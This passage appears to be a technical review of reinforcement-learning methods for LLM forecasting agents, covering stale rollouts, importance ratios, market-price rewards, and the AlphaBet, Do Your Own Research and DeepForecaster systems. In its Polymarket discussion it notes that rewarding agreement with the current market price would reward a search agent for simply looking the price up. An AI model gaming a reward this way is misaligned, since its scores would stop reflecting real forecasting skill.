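The lag would build up gradually. For the first 90 days, no rewards arrive and the original model answers everything. On day 90 it gets its first update, from its own rollouts. The next day's rewards are for rollouts from a model one round older than the current one, and the gap keeps growing until it reaches 90 rounds, about six months after the start. If the eight-day experiment were repeated with a 90-day wait, the lag would therefore never exceed seven rounds. The repeat could show that a model learns from distant outcomes, but it would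 provide little evidence about whether training still works with very stale rollouts.

### Correcting for an outdated policy

The policy-gradient update assumes that the current policy wrote the rollouts. Suppose the old policy opened 40% of its rollouts with a certain query, and the current policy would do so in only 10%. The stored batch then contains that opening four times too often. Multiplying the weight of each such rollout by 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, restores the right proportion. This factor is the *importance ratio*. For a whole rollout it is

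product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the rollout and π_new is the current one. The product covers only the tokens that the agent wrote. The search results are the same stored text under both policies, so they cancel out.

With this correction, stale rollouts give the right update on average, provided the old policy had some chance of writing whatever the new one might write. But the product is extremely unstable. An agent that searches several times and reasons between searches might write 2,200 tokens. If the ratio averages 0.99 per token (as a geometric mean), the product is

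0.99²²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000000025

or about 2.5 in ten billion. With an average of 1.01, it is about 3.2 billion. A change of one percent per token can thus make a rollout count for nothing or drown out every other rollout in the batch.

The loss can be expressed as an *effective sample size*, the number of fresh rollouts that would be as informative as the weighted ones. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of s, a rough formula for the share that remains useful is

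exp(−2,200 × s²)

For s = 0.01 this is 80%. For s = 0.05 it is 0.4%, so an evening's 2,000 rollouts would be worth about eight.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. They *clip* this ratio, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in an unsuccessful rollout stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

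After 90 rounds, many tokens may be outside the clipping limits before the update begins. Suppose the agent has since learned to check the central bank's calendar, and the probability of a token in that query has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, giving a ratio of 2. If the old rollout earned a good reward, clipping removes the token from the update. If it earned a bad reward, standard clipping doesn't apply, and the update discourages the token with double weight. The agent would then unlearn the good habit of checking the calendar faster than it could reinforce it.

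Per-token ratios also correct for only part of the change in the policy. They account for how likely the current policy is to choose a token in a given situation, but not for how likely it is to reach that situation. If the agent would no longer make the first query in an old rollout, the tokens it wrote after reading the results still count almost fully, even though it may never see those results again. This makes per-token correction biased, but it is much less noisy than correcting for both probabilities.

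### How stale is too stale?

Researchers have tested stale rollouts mainly on mathematics, where they let text generation run ahead of training to keep processors busy. *AReaL* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary PPO lost accuracy when rollouts could be several model versions old. A *decoupled* objective did better. It uses importance weights to correct for the old policy but sets the clipping limits around a more recent one, so that tokens don't start outside the limits. With this objective, results stayed close to those from fresh rollouts up to a lag of about eight versions.

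In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) argued that clipping discards too many informative tokens from stale rollouts. They replaced it with a limit on the average squared size of the changes, which removes only the most extreme tokens. Their models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on rollouts at least 256 updates old and matched the results of training on fresh ones.

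A lag of 90 daily rounds may be less safe than the comparison suggests, because each round in FutureWorld contains more than one update. The program processes resolved questions in batches of 32. If each batch contains 32 questions, a round of 322 questions takes about ten updates, and 90 rounds take about 900. A developer could make fewer, larger updates, but the model might learn more slowly. Forecasting rewards also depend on chance, while mathematics rewards are exact, so a method that tolerates staleness or noise separately may not tolerate both at once.

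Correcting for staleness also requires the probabilities that the old policy gave to its tokens, and it is sensible to save these when the agent writes its answer. With a one-day delay, a developer could instead recompute them from yesterday's copy of the model. But a 90-day delay would require keeping a copy for every round, which would take about 1.4 terabytes in total for an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the probabilities for 180,000 rollouts of 2,200 tokens each would take less than two gigabytes.

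Forecasting allows another solution, because a known outcome can be used to score any forecast, including ones the agent never made. When the outcome arrives, the current model can read the stored search results, reason again and receive a reward for its new forecast, so the reasoning is no longer stale. Live training then becomes a form of training on past events, with evidence recorded before the outcome. But the model can't try new searches, because the web has changed, so the stored queries remain stale. It has also trained on other outcomes during the 90-day wait, and some of those may reveal this one.

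### What theory predicts about delay

The theory of learning with late feedback predates language models. A central reference, *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* by Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), measures *regret*, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. When outcomes come from a stable random process, delay increases the regret by an amount that depends on how much feedback is outstanding, and this increase matters less as the run gets longer. When outcomes can follow any pattern, including one chosen to mislead the learner, delay multiplies the regret.

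The multiplication comes from running several copies of a learner in rotation. With a delay of 90 rounds, 91 copies take turns, so each receives its feedback before its next turn but gets only one round in 91. For methods whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, total regret rises by a factor of √91, or about 9.5. In FutureWorld, this would mean training 91 separate agents, each about four times a year.

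Real events lie between the two cases. They follow patterns stable enough to learn, but wars and new governments change those patterns, sometimes within the 90 days. The favourable result suggests that a long delay hurts mostly at the start, and that waiting and asking many questions in parallel can make up for it. Neither result is guaranteed to hold for a language model, because the theory covers much simpler learners, not a neural network in which every update affects all forecasts.

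### Scoring against a later market price

A developer can also shorten the wait by using a reward that arrives before the outcome. If a prediction market covers the question, the developer can score the agent's forecast against the market price a week later, which reflects the additional news.

Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents, the true chance is 40%, and a week later the price will be either 35 or 45 cents with equal probability. The later price has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with 49 for the outcome. The earlier sample-size formula works for any target whose average is correct, with the target's variance in place of p(1 − p). To detect an error of ten points, a developer needs about 384 independent outcomes but only four of these prices. Training on the later price would also use rollouts that are seven rounds old instead of 90.

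All this assumes that the market price is right on average. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between the two rewards as a tradeoff between variance and bias, because prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. If a market regularly overpriced dramatic events, a model trained on its prices would learn to overestimate their probability.

Market prices are nevertheless hard to beat as forecasts. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) compares them with the forecasts of models trained on trading data, across 120 resolved markets. The models made forecasts after 20% of the trading, after half of it and 24 hours before settlement. Over the three stages combined, the latest price had a better Brier score and log score than any of the models. The models saw little beyond the trading history, so a search agent might find information they missed.

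Levy tested a related reward, the market price at the time of the forecast. The training questions came from the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume, and another model supplied a short news summary for each. The reward was the log score averaged over the two possible outcomes, weighted by the market's probabilities. Levy trained each size of model twice and measured the same score at the start and end of training, where higher is better:

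| Model | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained | −0.62 | |

All three small models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average after no more than 512 questions, but the 7-billion-parameter runs varied widely, and size made no clear difference. Levy concluded that the short summaries were now limiting performance. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in time for the market to resolve to yes, and the trained model answered 100% while the market stood at 0.6%.

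These scores measure agreement with the market, not with events, so they can't show whether the models would have forecast the outcomes better. Levy found that eight of the 1,024 summaries written for two versions of the experiment contained the exact price or one close to it. That was too few to explain the results, but training a search agent to match the current price would reward it for looking the price up.

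A later price is harder to copy because it doesn't exist yet. It can also reward an agent for knowing more than the market. Suppose the agent finds a court filing that traders have overlooked and forecasts 60% when the price is 40%. Scoring against the current price penalizes the agent for being right, while scoring against next week's price rewards it if traders have found the filing by then. But the agent would gain just as much from predicting enthusiasm that lifts the price for a week and then fades, a skill that has little to do with forecasting the event.

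For this reason, a price works better as a supplement to the outcome than as a replacement. Lee and colleagues recommend this in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), because a model trained only to match the market will struggle to surpass it. They also suggest taking each market's reliability into account and using prices only for questions that have a market. Many questions about a particular company or town have no market, so the agent still has to wait for their outcomes.

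## Training the search as well as the forecast: AlphaBet and Do Your Own Research

Most of the models described so far were given their evidence, so training improved only the conclusions they drew from it. FutureWorld trained agents to search, but the agents were small and the training lasted only eight days. Two teams went further in October 2026. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet to search a large news archive, and Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an agent to search the web.

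### Missing a document or misreading it

A search agent can forecast badly because it never found an important document or because it drew the wrong conclusion from one it found. Tao and colleagues compared the two causes in their benchmark, ForecastGym. They took the 111 cases in which the tested models trailed the market by more than 0.1 in Brier score. For each case, a language model that knew the outcome looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast.

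Some cases were plain misreadings. All four models had read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 transits in a certain week, yet three of them gave a probability between 43% and 60% that there would be more than 225. The market probability was 6%. But missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. In most cases of missing information, another search service had returned the fact, or the model that planned the searches had never looked for it.

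The judging model had hindsight and could pick out facts that would have seemed unimportant at the time, so the true ratio may well be smaller. Still, switching the search service alone changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by only 0.027. Training a model only to read search results better therefore leaves a large source of error in place.

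### An information gap and a reporting gap

Ye and colleagues turned this distinction into an equation. For any forecast date, let

- q be the probability that a perfect forecaster would give after reading the whole archive up to that date;
- h be the probability that the same forecaster would give after reading only what the agent found;
- p be the probability that the agent reports.

For a yes-or-no question and the ordinary Brier score, the agent's average loss beyond what chance makes unavoidable is

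average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term is the *information gap* and the second is the *reporting gap*. The cross term cancels because h is the average of q over all cases where the agent would have found the same evidence, so the two gaps add up exactly.

Suppose an agent is researching a merger and finds only general news coverage, which supports a 60% chance of completion. The archive also contains a letter from the regulator that the agent missed. In half of such cases the letter is encouraging and raises the chance to 80%, and in the other half it lowers it to 40%. The agent reports 70%. Then

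information gap = ½ × (0.80 − 0.60)² + ½ × (0.40 − 0.60)² = 0.04

reporting gap = (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.01

The agent's average score is 0.25, the same as if it had always answered 50%. A perfect forecaster who had read every letter would still average 0.20 because of chance, and only an agent that looks for the letter can reach that score. If a program supplied the general coverage and always left out the letter, training could teach the model to answer 60%, but its average score would never fall below 0.24.

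The equation holds on average but not in every case. For example, when the letter is encouraging, the agent's unjustified 70% is closer to the right answer than a justified 60% would be. The equation also assumes that the agent knows nothing about the outcome beyond what the archive contains, so it would not hold if the result had leaked to the agent.

Facts outside the archive don't count towards the information gap. In one of Tao and colleagues' cases, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, while traders gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000 copies. The traders had probably seen sales data that no news search would find, and an agent limited to news can't learn to find it.

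Training on outcomes reduces the sum of the two gaps, but not necessarily both, and a better score alone doesn't show which one shrank.

### The archive and the questions

AlphaBet trains in Forecast-Dojo, the dated news archive described earlier. Ye and colleagues, an overlapping team with the same first author, had published it a month before AlphaBet. Besides the articles, it contains 1,568 resolved Polymarket events, which they selected from about 27,600 candidates. An event had to last at least eight days, trade actively on most of those days, and have enough news in the archive for an informed forecast. A language model judged whether there was enough news and rejected events whose outcomes were revealed in the search results.

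The number of forecast dates for each event is about the square root of the number of days available, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 25 available days gets five. The program divides the period into equal stretches and picks one day from each, favouring days when the market price moved or there was a lot of news. The last date is at least two days before the market closes.

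One filter removes events for which the market gave the eventual outcome an average probability of roughly 95% or more. An event that traders priced at 97% is therefore removed if it happened, but can stay if it didn't. This makes upsets more common in the remaining data than in reality, which could make a trained model slightly too cautious about near-certainties. The effect is probably small, because this filter and a related one together removed only about a tenth of the events that reached that stage.

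The archive is useful for forecasting. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on the 230 events they had set aside, and all 12 forecast better with the research tools than without. Average scores with the tools also improved as an event approached, while scores without them stayed equally poor.

### One outcome, several forecasts

Ye and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air, released on 28 July 2025. They used 1,028 events with a total of 3,965 forecast dates, all from August 2025 to February 2026, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

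On each date the agent starts a new conversation. It can search the archive up to that day, read full articles and run short Python programs, with a limit of 200 tool calls. It then gives a probability for every possible outcome. The reward is the negative Brier score, with deductions for malformed answers and for calls to tools that don't exist. The system runs 16 rollouts for each event and date, compares their rewards only with one another, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, for the reasons given in the Polymarket section.

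Forecasts from every date are scored against the same final outcome. Suppose the evidence available in early May gives a strike a 30% chance, rising to 55% by the middle of the month and 85% by the end. If the strike happens, the early forecast of 30% gets the worst score of the three. Forecasting 30% on that evidence still gives the best score on average, because 30% of the events with evidence of that strength will happen.

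The 3,965 event-dates share only 1,028 outcomes, so reusing them in this way reduces the effect of luck less than 3,965 separate outcomes would. If the strike is called off at the last minute, the update lowers the forecasts for all three dates. The extra dates do give the model practice with different amounts of evidence, from vague early reports to detailed late ones.

### AlphaBet's results

As in the comparison of AlphaBet's rewards in the Polymarket section, the Brier scores here are summed over all of a question's options, so they can't be compared with the figures of around 0.2 reported for other systems. For a yes-or-no question, this sum is twice the ordinary score. Giving K options equal probabilities scores 1 − 1/K, which is 0.875 for eight options, about the average number in the test events. On Forecast-Dojo, the baselines are 0.771 for equal probabilities and 0.498 for the market.

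For the other test, Ye and colleagues took 343 questions from the two lowest levels of FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. All test questions date from March to May 2026. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 (0.685–0.777) | 51.3% | 0.612 (0.561–0.664) |
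| The same with the BLF program | 45.8% | 0.671 (0.630–0.711) | 51.1% | 0.592 (0.547–0.639) |
| OpenForecaster training | 42.8% | 0.765 (0.719–0.809) | 52.6% | 0.583 (0.545–0.622) |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 (0.619–0.714) | 53.2% | 0.540 (0.494–0.590) |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with notes | 49.3% | 0.630 (0.577–0.685) | 55.2% | 0.545 (0.499–0.592) |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 (0.574–0.677) | 57.9% | 0.528 (0.483–0.576) |
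| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 (0.573–0.675) | 58.9% | 0.497 (0.444–0.552) |

On Forecast-Dojo, training closed 45% of the gap between the original model and the market, and brought a fairly small open model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The intervals reflect the choice of test questions, but not how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

BLF, from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is a program that guides a model without training it. The model keeps a written record of its current probability, evidence and open questions, and revises the record as it researches. Each BLF forecast here is an average of four runs, which usually improves the score, but AlphaBet scored better with single runs, so training achieved more than careful prompting did with the same model.

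The OpenForecaster row is for a model that trained on ready-made passages and then had to search. Ye and colleagues trained it by applying the OpenForesight method to GLM-4.5-Air with 52,183 new questions. The Brier comparison on Forecast-Dojo is somewhat unfair to this model because it gives a probability for only one answer, and the scoring divides the remaining probability equally among the other options. Its accuracy, which doesn't depend on that division, also rose by only about one point. The trained model used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original, apparently because it had practiced with supplied evidence.

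### How much the extra dates helped

To test whether using several dates per event helps, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events with only one date each, and spread those dates evenly over early, middle and late stages. Both versions had the same number of rollouts and updates.

The single-date version achieved 60% of the full improvement in Brier score on Forecast-Dojo and 86% on FutureX. Most of AlphaBet's gain therefore came from training a searching agent on outcomes at all, although the paper's summary attributes the gain to multi-date training. On Forecast-Dojo, multi-date training helped early forecasts most. It improved the score by a further 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 within the last three days. On FutureX the further improvement was only 0.012, too little to be sure of with 343 questions.

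The comparison also doesn't show why training on multiple dates helped. The model may have benefited from seeing the same event develop, or just from training on 3,965 different situations. Both versions used the same number of rollouts, so the single-date version repeated each situation almost four times as often and may have overfitted. Training on 3,965 separate events with one date each would settle the question. It would probably also work better than multi-date training because it would include nearly four times as many independent outcomes, so multi-date training makes most sense when resolved events are scarce.

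### Swapping the evidence and the reader

Because of the two gaps, we need to test finding information separately from judging it. Ye and colleagues saved the articles and search results that the original model and AlphaBet had each collected for every test question. They removed all queries, reasoning and forecasts, then gave each collection to four models that could read but not search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

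| Reader | Evidence from the original model | Evidence from AlphaBet | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every reader did better with AlphaBet's evidence, by 0.011 to 0.016, and all four differences are statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not involved in the training, so the evidence AlphaBet found must be useful to readers in general, not just to AlphaBet. This is the best evidence so far that rewards from late outcomes can improve search.

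The improvement in reading was about four times as large. Given identical evidence, AlphaBet beat the original model by 0.058 to 0.060. Part of this gain has little to do with reading, because AlphaBet was also ahead by 0.035 when neither model saw any evidence. Without evidence, the original model was so overconfident that it scored worse than a forecast giving every option the same probability, and a good part of what AlphaBet learned was to be less confident.

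This result seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues' finding that missing information hurts forecasts more than misreading does. The two results can both be true if searching is harder to train. A change in the final probability affects the reward directly, but a better query helps only if the search returns a useful article, the agent reads it, and the forecast then moves in the right direction. Rollouts in the same group also differ in how the agent reports its probability, and this variation hides the smaller effect of the evidence. Some developers therefore reward individual research steps, as in DeepForecaster, which the next section describes.

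Replacing the model that reads the evidence is a simpler way to improve the forecasts. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623 with the evidence the original model gathered, slightly better than AlphaBet scored with its own. For anyone who can afford it, this replacement helps as much as the whole training run, which took about 62 hours on 136 graphics processors.

### Notes that earn nothing for later forecasts

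In one version of AlphaBet, the agent writes a notebook on each date and receives it on the next. The notebook lists the agent's probabilities, the evidence so far and the open questions. This version did slightly worse than the one that started afresh on each date, although human forecasters work with notes in this way.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward is the cause. Each date's reward goes only to the text the agent wrote on that date. Suppose an agent makes the same forecast in two rollouts on 1 March and earns −0.50 in both. In the first, it also writes in its notebook that a court will rule on 20 March, and in the second it doesn't. On 21 March it looks up the ruling in the first rollout and earns −0.20, but misses it in the second and earns −0.60.

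| Advantage | 1 March, including the notes | 21 March |
|---|---|---|
| First rollout, own date's reward only | 0 | +0.20 |
| Second rollout, own date's reward only | 0 | −0.20 |
| First rollout, with later rewards added | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Second rollout, with later rewards added | −0.20 | −0.20 |

AlphaBet's rule gives no reward for the useful note. The only reward for the notebook itself depends on its format and on whether its probabilities match the submitted forecast. The comparison on 21 March is also misleading, because the first agent gets credit for work that the note made easy. An agent that inherits a poor notebook and does well given that notebook may still receive a negative advantage.

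Adding later rewards to earlier steps, as in the last two rows, would reward the agent for writing the note, but it would also reward everything else the agent wrote on 1 March for whatever happened to go well three weeks later. With up to ten dates per event, the training signal for the early steps would be very noisy. Ye and colleagues leave this problem to future work and mention learned estimates of a notebook's value as one option.

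Untrained models don't gain much accuracy from notes either. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues found that a notebook improved the Brier scores of six of the twelve models and worsened the rest. But it made research cheaper, by a median of 24% for the five commercial models, because agents repeated fewer searches. Tao and colleagues found that notes made forecasts steadier. One model's forecast changed by an average of 4.5 percentage points from one date to the next with notes, compared with 8.4 without memory.

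Steadiness can also preserve a mistake. Before the Norwegian central bank's decision in September 2026, all four of Tao and colleagues' models stressed falling inflation in their notes. The probability they gave to a rate rise drifted down while the market's went up, and the bank then raised rates. Training would penalise an error like this if the reward also applied to the notes. Without such a reward, training does little to teach the agent what is worth writing down.

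### Do Your Own Research: the web behind three filters

Afifi and colleagues let their agent search the web instead of a stored archive. That gives it a much wider range of sources, but the web already contains the outcomes of all the training questions.

For each question, the agent has up to ten turns and three web searches. It can also open pages (which another model summarises), read old versions of Wikipedia articles, retrieve financial and economic data up to the cutoff, and extrapolate a trend. With every tool call, it is supposed to state its current probability and evidence, an idea taken from the BLF program. It finishes by submitting a probability.

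Everything it retrieves first passes through three filters:

- a list of blocked sites, which keeps out prediction markets and copies of them;
- a date filter, which drops pages published after the cutoff and deletes lines that mention later facts;
- a small language model, Claude Haiku, which reads each remaining result and decides whether to keep it.

Afifi and colleagues tested five models for the last job. Haiku made no mistakes on their labelled examples, and the other four tended to throw out legitimate evidence.

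The training set has 2,113 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with cutoffs 7 to 90 days before resolution. The market price at the cutoff was always between 10% and 90%, which excludes easy questions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, trained on the set once, in 33 updates of 64 questions each, with eight rollouts per question. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the agent never submitted a forecast. Submitting 50% always earns 0.75, so the agent can always do better than by not submitting a forecast.

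After training, the model submitted a forecast for nearly every test question, up from 79%. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it attempted an average of 2.25 searches, down from 3.8.

The filters seem to have stopped most leaks. The agents scored around 0.25, which would be hard to explain if the answers had often got through.

### Do fewer searches show better judgement?

Afifi and colleagues attribute the drop in searches to the model learning to repeat fewer queries after empty or blocked results and to reason more from the evidence it had. They conclude that it learned to forecast by learning how to search and when not to.

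The search limit may explain much of the decline in search attempts, which would make the decline less impressive. Only three searches were allowed per question, but the untrained model attempted 3.8 on average, so at least 0.8 attempts per question exceeded the limit. If the trained model stays within the limit, dropping these futile attempts accounts for at least half of the decline. Wasting fewer turns would also help it submit a forecast within the ten turns allowed. These are real improvements, but they concern the rules of this program rather than the value of evidence.

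The model may also have adapted to the filters. Afifi and colleagues print a complete rollout for a question about whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. The trained agent begins with a reminder to keep "outcome words" out of its query to avoid retrieving later information. This habit makes sense when a filter removes such pages, but it is useless for forecasting an event that is still open. The agent searches for the old nuclear deal and then for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, and the filter rejects two of the pages it tries to open. By then its forecast has fallen from 15% to 10%.

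The agent's third and last search finds an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 reporting that the two countries are negotiating, and the agent raises its forecast to 75%. It then reads the article, notices that the talks go through intermediaries while the question requires Trump's presence, and submits 20%. No meeting took place, and the forecast scored 0.04. If the agent had skipped the last search and submitted 10%, it would have scored 0.01. The most informative search of the rollout made the score worse, so a reward based on this one question would have favoured stopping early. Such accidents should cancel out over many questions, but 2,113 questions is not many for learning something as subtle as when another search is worthwhile.

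In another of the team's experiments, a run with search switched off, calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.103. It fell by more than in the run with search, and ended lower. This weakens the link between calibration and searching, because the model learned to state suitable probabilities without learning to search.

Counting searches can't settle the matter, because in other work training has raised the number in one case and lowered it in another. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's research, and its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast while its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. The OpenForecaster version of GLM-4.5-Air searched less and gained little. Across 12 untrained models, how much forecasts improved over an event's life correlated only weakly with the number of searches (0.31) and more strongly with the amount of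 new evidence a model wrote down (0.74).

A better test would be to give each model's collected evidence to independent readers, as in the AlphaBet experiment. Another would be to run the trained agent on open questions, where there is nothing to filter. If the agent still searched less and forecast just as well, the case that its judgement had improved would be much stronger.

### A score of 0.254

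The paper's main result is that the trained model outperformed every leading model tested, at about 5% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5. On 265 test questions, it had an ordinary yes-or-no Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Opus 4.5. A missing answer counts as a forecast of 50%.

Afifi and colleagues give no interval for the difference of 0.002, but we can estimate its width. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Over 265 questions, the standard error is 0.15 / √265, or about 0.009. This is more than four times the reported lead, so the two models are tied. Showing that a lead of 0.002 is real would take more than 20,000 questions.

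Always answering 50% scores exactly 0.250, slightly better than either. A model that declined every question would have received the same score and finished first. Even with all their tools, the agents on average did not measurably beat answering 50% every time. The market price at the cutoff scored 0.189, so traders at that moment knew a good deal more.

The team had decided in advance to look separately at the 104 questions that the market priced between 30% and 70%. On these, the trained model scored 0.274, Opus 4.5 scored 0.281 and the other models scored between 0.295 and 0.319. Afifi and colleagues conclude that training helps most when the crowd is undecided and agents must rely on their own research. But all the models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% on every question, while the market scored 0.232. Forecasts closer to 50% would have improved every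 model's score, so the trained model may have done best among them because it was less overconfident.

Its better calibration fits that explanation. The calibration figures are uncertain, because Afifi and colleagues sorted 265 forecasts into ten bins of about 26 each. With so few forecasts per bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of roughly 0.06 by chance. The fall from 0.185 to 0.128 therefore removes a larger share of the avoidable error than it seems to, though the 0.185 figure excludes the fifth of the questions that the untrained model never answered.

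The result shows that a cheap model can catch up with a far more expensive one under the same conditions. Those conditions were unusually restrictive, with three searches and strict filters. Opus 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Opus 4.8 had come out in May 2026.

### What the market price is worth

Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from all the agents in these comparisons. When they made it available, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the Qwen model's by about 0.04, whether trained or not. These differences are several times as large as any training effect the team measured, so a comparison between two agents means little if only one of them has seen the price.

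Hiding the price during training keeps the rollouts from copying it. If all eight rollouts of a question copied the same price, they would earn nearly the same reward, and comparing them would give almost no information about which searches were useful.

In practice, an agent should normally see the market price if there is one, but models don't make full use of it. Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the current quotes and let it trade. Its forecasts moved only about halfway to the market's. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so it would have scored better by matching the market's forecasts.

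Past prices seem to help an agent much less than the current price does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a tool that gave an agent the last 60 days of prices to help it judge how far to trust the market. The tool appeared to add nothing to ordinary web search, perhaps because the model didn't know how to interpret the data. AlphaBet's training doesn't teach this either. Forecast-Dojo keeps market prices out of the agent's prompt, so the agent gets no practice in deciding when to depart from them.

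## DeepForecaster: rewarding the research instead of the outcome

Training on outcomes improved AlphaBet's use of the evidence much more than its searches. A developer can instead reward the research itself, as Jingyi Chai and colleagues did with DeepForecaster in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The reward comes from a second model that reads the agent's work without access to the event's outcome.

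### Correct forecasts from flawed research

Chai and colleagues first collected 150 rollouts from leading agents on 30 open Polymarket questions and checked them by hand for reasoning errors. For example, agents overstated their evidence or changed a probability without a reason. Agents picked the right outcome about as often in rollouts with errors as in those without.

If that holds in general, a correct forecast is weak evidence that the research behind it was sound. Suppose half of all rollouts are sound, and that sound ones are right 75% of the time and flawed ones 70%. After a correct forecast, the chance that the research was sound rises from 50% to 52%. In mathematics, where a sound solution might be right 95% of the time and a flawed one 10%, a correct answer raises that chance to 90%. Finding the one bad inference among twenty steps is harder still than judging the whole rollout.

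Chai and colleagues go too far in concluding that outcomes cannot reveal any error in the process. If the 150 rollouts split evenly into flawed and error-free ones, a gap of 15 percentage points in accuracy could still be due to chance. They also counted only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. An unjustified jump from 60% to 95% stays on the same side, but if the event fails to happen, it raises the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.90. Such errors worsen the Brier score on average, but it takes many forecasts for the effect to show.

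### Research in segments

DeepForecaster can search Google, read pages and use a tool called *fold*. When it finishes a line of inquiry, it calls fold and writes a *belief state* with four parts: its current probabilities and the reasons for them, the evidence, a summary of its searches, and a to-do list of what to look up next. The harness then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the belief state. Each fold adds new evidence and search summaries to the old ones, but replaces the old probabilities and to-do list.

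The folds keep old search results from crowding out new ones. They also cut the rollout into segments, usually four or five, that a judge can score one at a time.

The judge is GLM-5.2, a large open model. It reads one segment and its starting belief state, then scores five dimensions: search, evidence, inference, probability and history (the quality of the belief state). Each dimension has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Under its instructions, the judge must not make its own forecast or reward length, and an agent may keep its forecast unchanged if it found no reason to revise it.

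In an invented segment, the agent is forecasting whether a regulator will approve a vaccine by 31 March. It finds the regulator's calendar, which lists a decision on 20 March. It then sees a search extract that mentions a favourable staff review, and raises its forecast from 50% to 80% without opening the article.

| Dimension | Points | Reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 + 1 + 2 | It never checked how often decisions slip |
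| Evidence | 2 + 2 + 0 | It relied on an unopened article |
| Inference | 2 + 0 + 1 | It ignored a possible delay |
| Probability | 2 + 1 + 0 | The jump was too large for the evidence |
| History | 2 + 1 + 2 | The belief state omits the doubt about timing |

The segment earns 20 of 30 points, so its score U is 0.67. The reward is then

r = U if the segment is valid, and r = −1 if it is not

A segment is invalid if it contains a fabricated fact, a distorted belief state, a switch to a different event or date, a leaked outcome or an impossible probability. For example, if the agent had written in its belief state that the staff review recommended approval without conditions, when the extract did not include this, the reward would have dropped from 0.67 to −1.

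The rewards can all be calculated while the question is still open, so Chai and colleagues could train on the live web without filtering by date or waiting for outcomes. They used 680 questions with four rollouts each. At the usual number of folds, that gives about 13,000 segment rewards, compared with 680 outcomes for outcome training.

### What the rubric would have to measure

Chai and colleagues prove that scoring segments can give the same average update as scoring outcomes, with less noise. The proof assumes an ideal rubric, whose score for a segment is

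r* = V(after the segment) − V(before the segment)

where V is the final reward the agent can expect at that point. With R for the actual final reward and z for the sum of the ∇ log π terms over the segment's tokens, the variance of the segment's update becomes

Var(rubric update) = Var(outcome update) − E[‖z‖² × Var(R | everything up to the end of the segment)]

The subtracted term is the luck that remains after the segment, both in the event and in the agent's later research.

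Suppose the final reward is the negative Brier score, and rollouts from a certain point earn −0.24 on average. A good segment then leads the agent to forecast 70% for an event whose true chance is 70%, which raises the expected reward to −0.21. The ideal rubric gives this segment +0.03. Scoring it by the outcome gives +0.15 if the event happens and −0.25 if it doesn't. These scores also average +0.03, but their standard deviation is 0.18, six times the size of the signal.

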